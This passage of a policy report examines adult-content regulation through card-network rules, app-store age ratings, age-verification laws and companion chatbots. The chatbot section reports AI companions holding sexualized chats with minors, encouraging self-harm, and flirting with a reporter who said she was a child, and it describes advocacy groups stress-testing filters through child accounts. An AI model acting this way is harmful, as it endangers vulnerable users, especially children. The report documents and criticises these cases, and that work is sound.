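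On August 7, 2025, six days after Mastercard's statement about game stores, President Trump issued an executive order on fair banking. It declared it unacceptable to deny people financial services because of their politics, their religion or their "lawful business activities," a phrase that would cover a pornographer or a maker of sex games. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC sends debanking letters to PayPal, Stripe, Visa, Mastercard* (2026) interprets the order as protecting customers from being refused service over their involvement in a lawful industry.

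Enforcement since then has been narrower. On March 26, 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe. His letter to Visa (FTC, 2026) warns the company not to refuse customers over their political or religious views, and not to tolerate member banks that do. It quotes the executive order's phrase about lawful business but does not mention adult content. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) thinks the FTC may act against a card network for what its banks do. The network could then no longer defend itself by saying that another company in the chain made the decision.

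Ferguson's reasoning would help adult creators if the FTC applied it to them. The FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The ACLU argued in 2023 that creators cannot avoid Mastercard because nearly every site takes it, and the 2026 letter makes much the same point about payment companies' market power. But Ferguson saw no obvious benefit in refusing people for their politics, whereas Mastercard can say that its adult rules protect victims of abuse. That defense is stronger for the consent rules than for removing a game with drawn characters.

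The letter also warns companies against acting inconsistently with their own terms of service. That gives adult sellers little help, because Mastercard's terms let it reject whatever it thinks might harm its brand, so a rejection could hardly breach them.

In October 2026 the OCC accused some of the country's largest banks of letting political concerns decide whom they served, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political 'Debanking'* (2026). The fair-banking campaign has not changed banks' incentives on sexual content, though its wording would allow it to. A bank that serves an adult site risks a $200,000 fine and perhaps a lawsuit from a victim, and no bank has faced a comparable penalty for dropping one.

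### The card rules on the four tests

The networks' rules cover more of their market than almost any code in the previous sections. Visa has more than half of the American card market and Mastercard a little under a quarter, so a site that refused both would lose most of its paying customers. Coverage is weaker among free sites funded by advertising, as Pornhub showed, and among sites that take payment in other ways. Customers who want forbidden material can move to those sites, but nobody appears to have measured how many do.

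Outsiders can see almost nothing about compliance. Sites send monthly reports to their banks, and Mastercard can ask to see them, but neither the reports nor the number of fines is public. The public learned more about adult producers' age records from the FBI's 29 inspections than it has learned about consent records from five years of the card rules. Sites plainly changed their behavior, but the number of videos they removed does not show whether they removed the right ones.

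The rules have lasted. Mastercard's 2021 requirements were still in its manual in February 2025, and Visa adopted similar ones instead of competing for sites that wanted a more lenient network. A film studio or distiller could win customers from its rivals by breaking its industry's code, but a card network has little to gain by accepting the most disreputable sites. Its main commercial reason to relax the rules is anger from ordinary cardholders, as in July 2025. Mastercard responded with a statement and left the banks to apply Rule 5.12.7.

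The Pornhub deletion is the strongest evidence that the networks' power reduced harm. It very probably removed a large amount of abusive material, at least from that site, along with a great deal that was lawful. There is no public measure of whether the 2021 rules reduced the number of people who find videos of themselves that they never agreed to. Mastercard could supply one, since the monthly reports list every complaint and removal request the sites receive.

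## App-store ratings and age-verification laws, 2022 to 2026

Before an app goes on sale in Apple's App Store, its developer answers a questionnaire about its content, and Apple calculates an age rating from the answers. Google Play uses a similar questionnaire from IARC, a coalition of ratings boards. Pornography websites used to have weaker checks, and usually asked visitors only to click to confirm that they were 18. Since 2023, Britain and 25 American states have required these sites to verify visitors' ages. Traffic to the sites that complied has fallen sharply, and some of their visitors have moved to sites that have not complied.

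### How an app gets its rating

Apple's questionnaire covers content such as swearing and violence, and features such as loot boxes and access to the open web. Apple uses the answers to set a rating for each country. In Australia, for example, the rating for apps with loot boxes rose from 15+ to 16+ in June 2026, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices to developers. Parents can block apps above a chosen age on a child's account.

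In 2025 Apple added ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+ to the existing 4+ and 9+, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Apple overhauls App Store age ratings with new categories*. Apple automatically re-rated existing apps using developers' earlier answers, 9to5Mac reported. Developers had until January 31, 2026 to answer new questions on violence, medical topics, parental controls and the app's features. They can raise the rating Apple calculates but not lower it, according to AppleInsider's *App Store developers must now provide more age rating details*.

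Developers who missed the deadline could not update their apps until they answered Apple's age-rating questions. In its reminder, which a developer quoted in *Apple’s age rating deadline*, Apple did not threaten to remove any app from sale. An app that nobody was updating could therefore stay in the store with a rating based on old answers.

Apple reviews apps before release, but nobody outside the company has to check developers' age-rating answers. A developer can also hide a feature during review and switch it on later. Apple rewrote its rule against this in 2026 and said it had blocked more than 150,000 apps with safety problems the previous year. That figure does not measure how many wrongly rated apps reviewers miss.

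The loot box studies found missing labels on Google Play and an adults-only game that Apple rated 4+. They checked only one kind of content, so they can't give an error rate for all ratings. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, must report on app stores by January 2027, and its review should be broader. In its *Call for evidence*, Ofcom asked what part the stores play in children's encounters with harmful content, and whether age checks at the store would protect children better.

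Apple has long banned pornography from its store rather than relying on ratings. The ban includes apps that generate nude images of real people. It protects children even if their parents have not set up controls, but it covers only apps. The phone's browser can still open pornographic websites, and lawmakers have mostly targeted those sites.

### Twenty-five states

Louisiana passed the first American age-verification law for pornography in 2022, and it took effect on January 1, 2023. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). Most of them use wording close to Louisiana's. They require pornography sites to check a government ID or use a comparable method, and sites that don't can face large fines.

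Pornhub, the largest site, blocked all visitors, adults included, in most of these states, but stayed open in Louisiana, where it uses an outside company to check ages. XVideos and XNXX, the next two largest, kept operating without checking ages. Brown, Davis and Pope (*Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, 2026) suggest that Pornhub had more to lose from a scandal after the events of 2020, while its Czech-owned rivals counted on foreign companies being hard to sue. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX.

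Compliance among smaller sites also seems low. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check providers on more than 1,500 websites in Georgia and Texas, but on few of the sites that describe themselves as mainly for adults. Their software could not detect checks that appear only after a visitor logs in, so the true number of sites with checks is higher.

### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

The Texas law covers commercial websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to Sidley's *Texas Age Verification Law Upheld*. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, sued to stop it.

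Federal judge David Ezra blocked Texas's age-verification law partly because he thought there were better, less restrictive ways to protect children. The Fifth Circuit appeals court restored the age checks but not the required health warnings, according to Tech Policy Press' *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*. The Supreme Court upheld the age checks 6–3 on June 27, 2025.

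The central question in the case was whether the law had to pass strict scrutiny, the test that parts of the federal age-records law had failed. In 2004 the Court had held that a federal law against exposing minors to sexual material online was probably unconstitutional because it burdened adults too much (Congressional Research Service, *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, 2025). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority in 2025, applied an easier test, intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important purpose without burdening much more speech than necessary.

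Thomas reasoned that a state may keep children away from sexual material that is obscene for them, and that adults have a right to see this material but no right to avoid proving their age. Asking for proof therefore "only incidentally burdens the protected speech of adults," which calls for intermediate scrutiny. This reasoning does not extend to violent games, because the Court has never treated violence as obscene for children, so California's ban on selling such games to minors had to pass strict scrutiny in 2011 and failed.

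According to a summary from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, the dissenters replied that the law restricts adults directly, because of what they want to see, and that the Court had applied strict scrutiny to similar laws in four earlier cases. FIRE, a free-speech group, objected in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content* that the majority had invented a category of "partially protected" speech to reach the result it wanted.

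Much depends on whether proving your age to a website is like showing a driver's license in a shop. A cashier looks at the card and hands it back, but a website or its contractor could keep a record of who asked to see what. The traffic figures suggest that many adults leave, and if they do so to avoid that risk, the burden on them is hard to call incidental.

### Where the visitors went

Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2026), in *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, used Google search data to study the early laws. They compared each state that passed a law with a blend of states that had not, to estimate what would have happened without the law. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest site that complied were 51 percent lower than expected. Searches for a large site that did not comply were 48.1 percent higher, and searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, were 23.6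 percent higher.

These percentages don't show how much of the audience moved, because each is measured from a different starting point. If the first site began with 1,000 searches a day and the second with 300, the first would lose 510 and the second would gain only 144. People may also visit a site without searching for it.

Brown and colleagues had better data, from Comscore, a market research company that pays about 550,000 Americans to let it record which sites they visit and for how long, even when they use a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open, from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. Time on Pornhub fell by 54 percent. The average device had spent 4.68 minutes a week on the 25 largest adult sites, and the table shows what happened to that time.

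| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the laws | 2.29 | 49 |
| It stayed on sites that restricted access, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
| It moved to sites that ignored the laws | 0.49 | 10 |
| It stopped | 0.49 | 10 |

Adults in these states therefore spent about a tenth less time on the largest adult sites. Brown and colleagues could not see VPN use directly, so they inferred it from the time people still spent on blocked sites. The data leave out private browsing, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, although people mostly watch pornography on phones.

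A bigger limitation is that the panel included no children, whom the laws are meant to protect. The indirect evidence on them is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, and teenagers may behave the same way. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, possibly because some children stopped watching on the family computer.

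Critics also claim that age checks push people toward more dangerous sites. Techdirt's *UK Age Verification Data Confirms What Critics Always Predicted* (2025) cites a Washington Post analysis of 90 of the largest sites in Britain. All 14 sites without checks had gained British visitors, and one had doubled its audience to more than 350,000 visits a month. Brown and colleagues found almost the opposite in the United States, where nearly all the viewing that moved went to XVideos and XNXX, with no detectable shift to sites outside the top 25. The two findings are compatible because, in most of the American states with laws, people who left Pornhub could go to two familiar sites that ignored the law. In Britain the biggest sites had added checks, so people who wanted to avoid them had to turn to smaller ones.

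### Britain's experiment

Britain's Online Safety Act requires sites that show pornography to use "highly effective" age checks, a duty that took full effect on July 25, 2025. Guidance from Ofcom, which enforces the duty, lists seven acceptable methods, including photo ID, credit card checks and software that estimates age from a picture of the visitor's face. Ticking a box to declare one's age does not count. Most sites that estimate age from faces also set a "challenge age," as British shops do for alcohol. A visitor who looks younger than 25, for example, has to prove their age in another way.

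The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks* reported that visits to popular sites fell sharply as soon as the checks began, while use of software to get around them surged. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that by June 2026 all ten of the most popular pornography sites in Britain had age checks. Of the top 100, 64 had checks, up from 41 in August 2025. Ten others blocked British visitors, and 26 showed pornography without any check.

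Ofcom also measured children's own behavior, which the American studies could not. It tracked the devices of a panel of children aged 8 to 14 between October 2025 and March 2026 and found that 8 percent visited a pornography site in a month. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks. Sixty-five percent of visits lasted under ten seconds, probably because many children met an age check and left.

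The other half also visited sites without checks and most likely saw pornography there. One 14-year-old boy had visited only Pornhub in an earlier round of the study, before the law took effect, but visited 25 sites in the later round. Children often found sites without checks through search engines, and in May 2026 a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites with no protection.

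Five children visited pornography sites in both rounds, and their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to 8. This is the most direct evidence that checks deter children, but the sample is very small, and the children may have used other devices that Ofcom was not tracking. Ofcom concluded that checks work on the sites that use them but not yet for pornography sites as a whole. However, *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), a study of several European countries, found that sites complied inconsistently and that no system it tested was reliable.

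By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 adult sites, nearly three quarters of which had then added age checks or blocked British visitors. Ofcom had also fined seven providers a total of about £4.4 million. In September Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £730,000, mostly for having no checks, and the site added them. The same month Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub's checks were good enough.

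### What a check reveals about an adult

An age check can connect a person's name or face to the pornography they watch. Users of the most common systems submit a name, email address, phone number or picture of their face, according to *Age Assurance Online* (2026), a report by KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University. Nearly all the British sites that Ofcom examined hire outside companies to check ages, and some told Ofcom that they learn little more than the result. This keeps a visitor's identity from the site but not from the company that checks their age.

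The main answer to this objection is that better methods exist. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank, points out that Apple, Google and Microsoft already verify many users' identities for purchases. EPPC (2025) proposes that phones and computers tell a site only whether the user is an adult. The site would not need to see an ID, and a VPN would no longer help users avoid the check, since it would not depend on their location.

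*Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) describes how a rule requiring age checks on the device might work for big manufacturers but not for small ones or for open-source software, which users can alter. Governments might then be tempted to ban such software or VPNs, which many employers rely on. Brown and colleagues add that checks on the device would not stop people from switching to sites that ignore the signal.

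Age checks that protect privacy seem technically possible, so the privacy objection is stronger against the current laws than against age checks in general. But the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law without requiring more private methods. The privacy group EPIC complained in *Supreme Court Rules that Government Can Impose Age Verification Requirements* (2025) that the ruling gave legislatures too little reason to require them.

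### Age checks at the app store

A Texas law also requires app stores to establish users' ages and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads an app or makes an in-app purchase. It covers every kind of app, so a teenager needs permission for a newspaper or a chess game as well as for a dating app.

A federal district judge blocked Texas's app age-verification law before it took effect. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit paused that order, saying Texas would probably succeed in its appeal (Law360, *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*). On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to block the law (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The law stays in force while the case continues (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026).

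The Supreme Court's refusal does not settle whether the law is constitutional, and the *Paxton* ruling gives Texas only limited help. That case concerned material that states may keep from children. Most apps contain no such material, and children also have free-speech rights.

Apple began applying the law on June 4, 2026, but only to new accounts in Texas. Parents must approve downloads, purchases and any "significant change" to an app, and they can withdraw approval later. Developers can ask Apple for a user's age category. They also decide which changes are significant, so the law still relies partly on their honesty, as the ratings do.

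Another weakness, according to KGI, is that a company can check that someone is an adult but can't easily check that they are the child's parent. ACT (2025), a trade group for app developers, told Ofcom that businesses with no reason to know whether a user is a child would have to start collecting that information, which would raise privacy concerns and increase costs.

### Whose interests the stores serve

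Apple takes a commission on sales, so a strict rule can cost it money, and Apple did little to enforce its rule on loot box odds. Its ban on pornography also costs it sales, but the ban protects the store's reputation with parents and governments, much as Mastercard's rule on offensive sales protects its brand. The pornography ban is also simple to explain, and unlike a ban on loot boxes, it affects a business that Apple never let into its store.

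Apple also changes its ratings when governments require it. In South Korea an official rating can replace the one Apple calculates, and developers in Brazil can apply to the justice ministry for a lower rating. But not every change has followed a law. From January 2027 Apple will require every app to declare whether it offers dating or a romantic chatbot. It will rate those that do 18+ in every country, though it cites only Brazil's rules. Adults can still download and pay for these apps, so the cost to Apple is probably small.

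On this evidence, the stores enforce rules strictly when a law requires it or when they have little to lose, but are lax when a rule threatens a large source of income.

### Ratings and age checks on the four tests

Age ratings cover almost every app in the big stores, but they do not control what a child opens in a browser. American age-verification laws apply in half the states, and adults in those states spent about half their time on the largest adult sites on ones that ignored the laws. British coverage is better among the most popular sites, but the top 100 attract only slightly more than a fifth of visitors to adult sites, and smaller sites are much less likely to have checks.

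Compliance with the age-check laws is easier to measure than the accuracy of app ratings, because outsiders can visit a website and see whether it asks for proof of age. Ofcom does this regularly and publishes the results. Apple's reports on its own enforcement do not include the share of ratings that are wrong.

Apple's ban on pornography has lasted because no developer can force it to choose between the rule and a large part of its revenue. Age-verification laws have survived their main test in court, but sites that add checks lose visitors and advertising income to those that do not. Since January 2026 the number of British top-100 sites with checks has fallen steadily, because sites without them have moved up the ranking, so continued compliance depends on Ofcom fining those sites quickly.

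Age-verification laws have somewhat reduced pornography viewing among adults, whom they were not meant to stop. Ofcom's study suggests that the checks turn away younger children who are not looking very hard, but that a determined 14-year-old can still find a site that doesn't check ages. There is little direct evidence on 15- to 17-year-olds, who were too old for Ofcom's panel and too young for Comscore's.

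## Companion chatbots under their makers' own rules, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, the makers of companion chatbots had no industry code. Each company wrote its own rules on sexual conversation and on users under 18, and could change them overnight for every user. Most changes came soon after a lawsuit, a news story or a regulator's letter, and outsiders who tested the new rules often found that they did not work as promised.

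### Who sells companionship

Some apps, such as Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Nomi, exist mainly for companionship. Users pick or design a character, which can play a friend, a romantic partner or a figure from fiction. Larger companies have entered the market too. Meta offers AI characters on Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's company xAI sells animated companions through its chatbot, Grok. Many people also confide in ChatGPT, which OpenAI built as a general assistant.

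Most of these apps are free to try and earn money from subscriptions. In 2023, Reuters reported that Replika charged about $70 a year for a version that could act as a romantic partner, and that about 250,000 of its 2 million users paid.

The best figures come from Character.AI, which had to disclose its finances when it went bankrupt in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarizes the chief executive's sworn declaration. In August 2026 the company took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, or roughly 44 cents for each of its approximately 12 million monthly users. Active users averaged about two hours a day on the app, although it is unclear whether that average predates the company's limits on minors. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and computing made up 45 percent of its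 costs.

A chatbot company that sells advertising has a reason to keep people talking, since it can show more advertisements in a longer conversation. Character.AI began selling advertising in mid-2025, when it already faced lawsuits over children's attachment to its chatbots.

Estimates of how many children use companions vary widely, depending largely on whether a companion means a kind of app or a way of using one. In a July 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in 2026 and found that only 8 percent had ever used one. But eSafety counted assistants such as ChatGPT separately, and 79 percent of the children had used a companion or an assistant. According to its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion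 apps*, 54 percent of the children who had used either had done so for purposes such as advice or talking about their feelings. That is about 43 percent of all the children surveyed.

### Replika takes away erotic chat and gives some of it back

The San Francisco company Luka, which launched Replika in 2017, included erotic role-play in the chatbot's paid version and advertised the feature on social media. In January 2023 Vice reported that some users were complaining of unwanted sexual advances from the chatbot.

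In early February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, saying the app endangered children and emotionally fragile people. Users opened an account by giving a name, an email address and a gender, and the app did not block those who told the chatbot they were children.

Within days of the Italian order, Replika's chatbots were refusing erotic conversation worldwide. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's founder, told Reuters that the change had nothing to do with the order or investors, and that she wanted to set safety standards for the field. The timing makes her denial hard to accept in full, but Luka could well have planned the change before the order arrived.

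Luka had not warned its customers of the change. Some described it as losing a partner, and moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention services. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Castelo and colleagues studied the reaction through users' posts and experiments in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). Many users felt that a different companion had replaced the one they knew. Those who felt this most strongly mourned more and valued the new version less. In further experiments, users of companion apps reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend.

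In late March Luka restored the old version, but only for people who had joined before February 1. This addressed the complaints of paying customers but not the Italian authority's concern about children, since the date someone joined has nothing to do with their age.

The Italian case ended in 2025, when the authority fined Luka €5 million. It found that in February 2023 the company had no proper legal basis for using people's data and no way of checking ages, and that the age check Luka had since added had faults. The authority had issued its first order two years before the fine, at almost the same time as a worldwide change to the product.

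### Character.AI and its teenage users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI in 2021, after Google declined to release a chatbot they had developed there. Their app opened to the public in September 2022. It accepted teenagers and used filters to block explicit material. Users made most of the characters themselves, so the company had to moderate a very large and changing collection.

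In February 2024 a 14-year-old in Florida, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October, and the company announced limits on sexual dialogue with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In December two Texas families with children aged 11 and 17 sued, alleging that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and described killing parents as a reasonable response to limits on screen time. The company announced a separate, more restrictive model for teenagers that month.

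Character.AI argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output, as it protects violent games. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case and said she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. The ruling exposed the company to a trial over whether its product was defective, a risk that game publishers had largely avoided.

Outside checks that year cast doubt on the teenage version. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, spent 50 hours talking to chatbots through accounts registered to children and counted 669 harmful exchanges, about one every five minutes. The groups chose what to test and what to call harmful, so the rate does not describe an ordinary teenager's experience. But the filters should have caught such exchanges on children's accounts. In October the Bureau of Investigative Journalism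 found a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child.

Disney also cited the groups' findings on grooming and sexual exploitation in a letter telling Character.AI to stop using its characters, which users had copied, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Character.AI removed them. Disney was protecting its copyright and reputation, but its letter brought changes faster than the parents' lawsuits had.

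On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, with an initial limit of two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and the FTC had recently begun an inquiry into seven chatbot makers. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the affected group at about 10 percent of 20 million users. That share was probably based on the ages users had entered, so it would have missed children who claimed to be adults.

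Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step." But she said the company had not explained how it would check ages or help young people cope with losing chatbots they had come to depend on (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Many teenagers were upset when the ban took effect (Jones, *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*). Replika's adult customers had reacted in much the same way two years earlier, though Character.AI at least gave its users four weeks' notice.

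In January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. Google had rehired the founders and licensed the company's technology in 2024 in a $2.7 billion deal. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reports that the settlement terms are secret and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The cases ended before a court decided whether a chatbot had caused a death or what precautions a maker owes its users.

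Kentucky sued the same week, alleging that a child could still reach open-ended chat by entering a false birth date and that the new Stories feature offered minors violent and romantic scenarios (Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026)). The state has not proved these allegations. In October, newly unredacted passages described conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves. Oberoi tried to produce similar replies and could not (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (2026)). This suggests that the filters had improved, but one reporter's test cannot show how often they fail.

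### A rule and its next owner

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Its ban on teenagers may not explain the failure. The company told the court that it could not have sustained the business even without its legal costs, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). Its monthly users also fell from about 20 million to 12 million, a drop much larger than the roughly 2 million users it had counted as minors, though the two totals may measure different things.

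On December 2 the company named an investor-backed firm, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer worth more than $32 million. Disney, which a year earlier had demanded that its characters come off the platform, won a license to some of the technology for $20 million.

Character.AI's bankruptcy sale raised the question of whether a company's promises bind its buyer. In October, Oregon and other states asked for any sale to include protections for children and private chats (Nguyen, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, 2026). By December, 42 state attorneys general had objected and wanted the buyer to keep Character.AI's original privacy commitments. The platform held chat histories for about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million belonging to minors, according to a report on the auction by The News International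 (2026).

The company replied that it was not selling data to a data buyer, that no under-18 accounts would transfer, and that the new owner would maintain its safety standards (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). A judge was due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8. Unless the court makes the limit on teenage users a condition of the sale, the buyer could lift it as easily as Character.AI imposed it, as far as the law allows.

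### Meta's written permission

Outsiders had to infer how strict Character.AI's rules were from its chatbots' behavior, but they could read some of Meta's rules after Reuters published parts of an internal document in August 2025. The document, more than 200 pages long, told staff and contractors which chatbot replies were acceptable. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to comment on a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing children under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved it.

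Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It removed the passages after Reuters asked about them, and called the examples mistaken and inconsistent with its policies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the fact that lawyers and policy staff had reviewed and approved the document.

Meta had also been warned. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots, some using celebrities' voices, would engage in sexual role-play with accounts registered to minors. Meta called the newspaper's tests contrived, but it stopped its main assistant from doing this on minors' accounts. The written guidance that Reuters later obtained still permitted romantic talk with children.

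After the August report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers. In October it promised controls that would let parents block AI characters and see what topics their children discussed. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready.

### xAI's companions and a 12+ rating

In July 2025, a month before the Reuters report, xAI added a flirtatious anime character named Ani to Grok. Users who kept talking to her could unlock sexualized behavior. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that Apple's App Store rated the Grok app suitable for ages 12 and up.

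xAI chose to sell what Replika had withdrawn and Character.AI had never allowed. Neither that rating nor Apple's ban on pornography kept Ani away from a 12-year-old with a subscription.

xAI did back down on pictures. In January 2026 it restricted Grok's image tools after users made a wave of sexualized images of real women and children without their consent, and regulators in several countries intervened. The images had identifiable victims who could complain. A teenager talking to an invented character is less likely to, and no comparable outcry forced xAI to withdraw its companions.

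### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversation for verified adults from December. He said the company was confident it could keep minors out and wanted to "treat adult users like adults." OpenAI delayed the feature to early 2026, then delayed it again. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on Financial Times reporting.

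OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content. When engineers added it to the training data, the models also produced scenes involving illegal acts, which were difficult to filter out.

The age check was also unreliable. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages with software instead of asking everyone for identification, and in internal tests the software was wrong about 10 percent of the time. That figure combines adults mistaken for minors with minors mistaken for adults, and only the second error gives minors access to the adult mode. If both error rates were 10 percent, about a million of every ten million teenage users would get access. A challenge age like the one on British pornography sites would reduce that number, but more adults would have to show a document.

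OpenAI's advisers feared that sexual conversation would deepen emotional attachments and endanger people's mental health. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, including that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. Some employees doubted that allowing such conversation fitted the company's mission. Investors asked why it would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside," and The Next Web suggested that this objection may have been decisive.

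OpenAI said it would research the long-term effects of explicit chats before offering them, and in September 2026 the feature still had no launch date (Crítica, a Brazilian newspaper, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). On August 18, 2026, the company introduced a stricter mode for teenagers and tried to enroll all of them automatically (Bonifacic, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, 2026). Within two months, Common Sense Media tested the mode and found that its safeguards did not work as promised (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

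### Four companies answer a regulator

Lawsuits and news stories concentrate on famous companies. The best information on smaller ones comes from Australia, where eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi on October 16, 2025, requiring each to answer detailed questions about its practices between July and September.

None of the four had robust age assurance. They relied on app store age ratings, users' self-reported ages, or both. The table lists other results, mostly from the companies' own answers.

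| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian children aged 10 to 17 who had ever used it | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Staff responsible for safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Referred users to help when it detected talk of self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tested all its models for dangerous replies | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Later change in Australia | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s | No free chat | Withdrew | Promised better age checks |

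Nomi said its seven employees shared the safety work, which is plausible, but a company that sells intimate conversation takes on the same risks whatever its size. Both Nomi and Chai allowed adult material, and neither alerted the authorities to attempts to create child abuse material. Chub AI had blocked explicit characters for Australians in July, but the notice it showed to people searching for some of those characters ended with "Please use a VPN."

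eSafety did not test the companies' filters, so a "yes" in the table means that a safeguard existed, not that it worked. Character.AI had the most staff and the most safeguards, and it was also the company facing the most serious lawsuits. It had far more users, and its size attracted more scrutiny, so the comparison does not show that its product was more dangerous than the others.

eSafety welcomed the later changes as positive developments. The notices were probably not the only cause. Chub AI's block took effect on October 1, two weeks before its notice arrived. Chai told the regulator that it had no free access in Australia as of March 8, 2026, the day before most of a new set of enforceable codes took effect. Requiring a subscription is not an age check, but it does put a payment between a child and the chatbot.

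### What adults gain, and whether they should choose

Some evidence supports leaving adult users alone. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a follow-up, people who used a companion every day for a week felt less lonely after each session. Maples and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3 percent, or about 30, said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show that Replika was responsible, but these students' reports are the strongest argument against treating the apps as merely a vice.

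Longer and heavier use looks less benign. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users. Those who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively and had little support from other people.

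Neither result proves that heavy use does harm, because lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The researchers assigned the ChatGPT users to different kinds of conversation but did not control how long they talked. The evidence for a short-term benefit is therefore fairly good, but the long-term effect is uncertain. A typical Character.AI user spends two hours a day on the service, which is closer to the heavy use that worries researchers than to a daily session in a one-week study.

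None of these studies isolates sexual conversation, so they don't show whether OpenAI was right to shelve its adult mode. Erotic fiction is legal for adults, and many people would object if a bookshop refused to sell it because some customers might become too attached. Unlike a novel, a companion chatbot replies, remembers and belongs to a company that profits when the customer keeps using it. When Character.AI banned teenagers, Jain argued that the same design features create dependence in people over 18.

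Adults can reasonably choose to use a companion chatbot if the age check works and the company is honest about what it sells. Replika reversed its customers' choice without notice. A rule requiring companies to warn users before changing or withdrawing a companion would have protected those customers without restricting anyone, but none of the five companies appears to have adopted one.

### Before the pressure or after it

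The table lists the main occasions on which a company restricted its companions or its sexual content.

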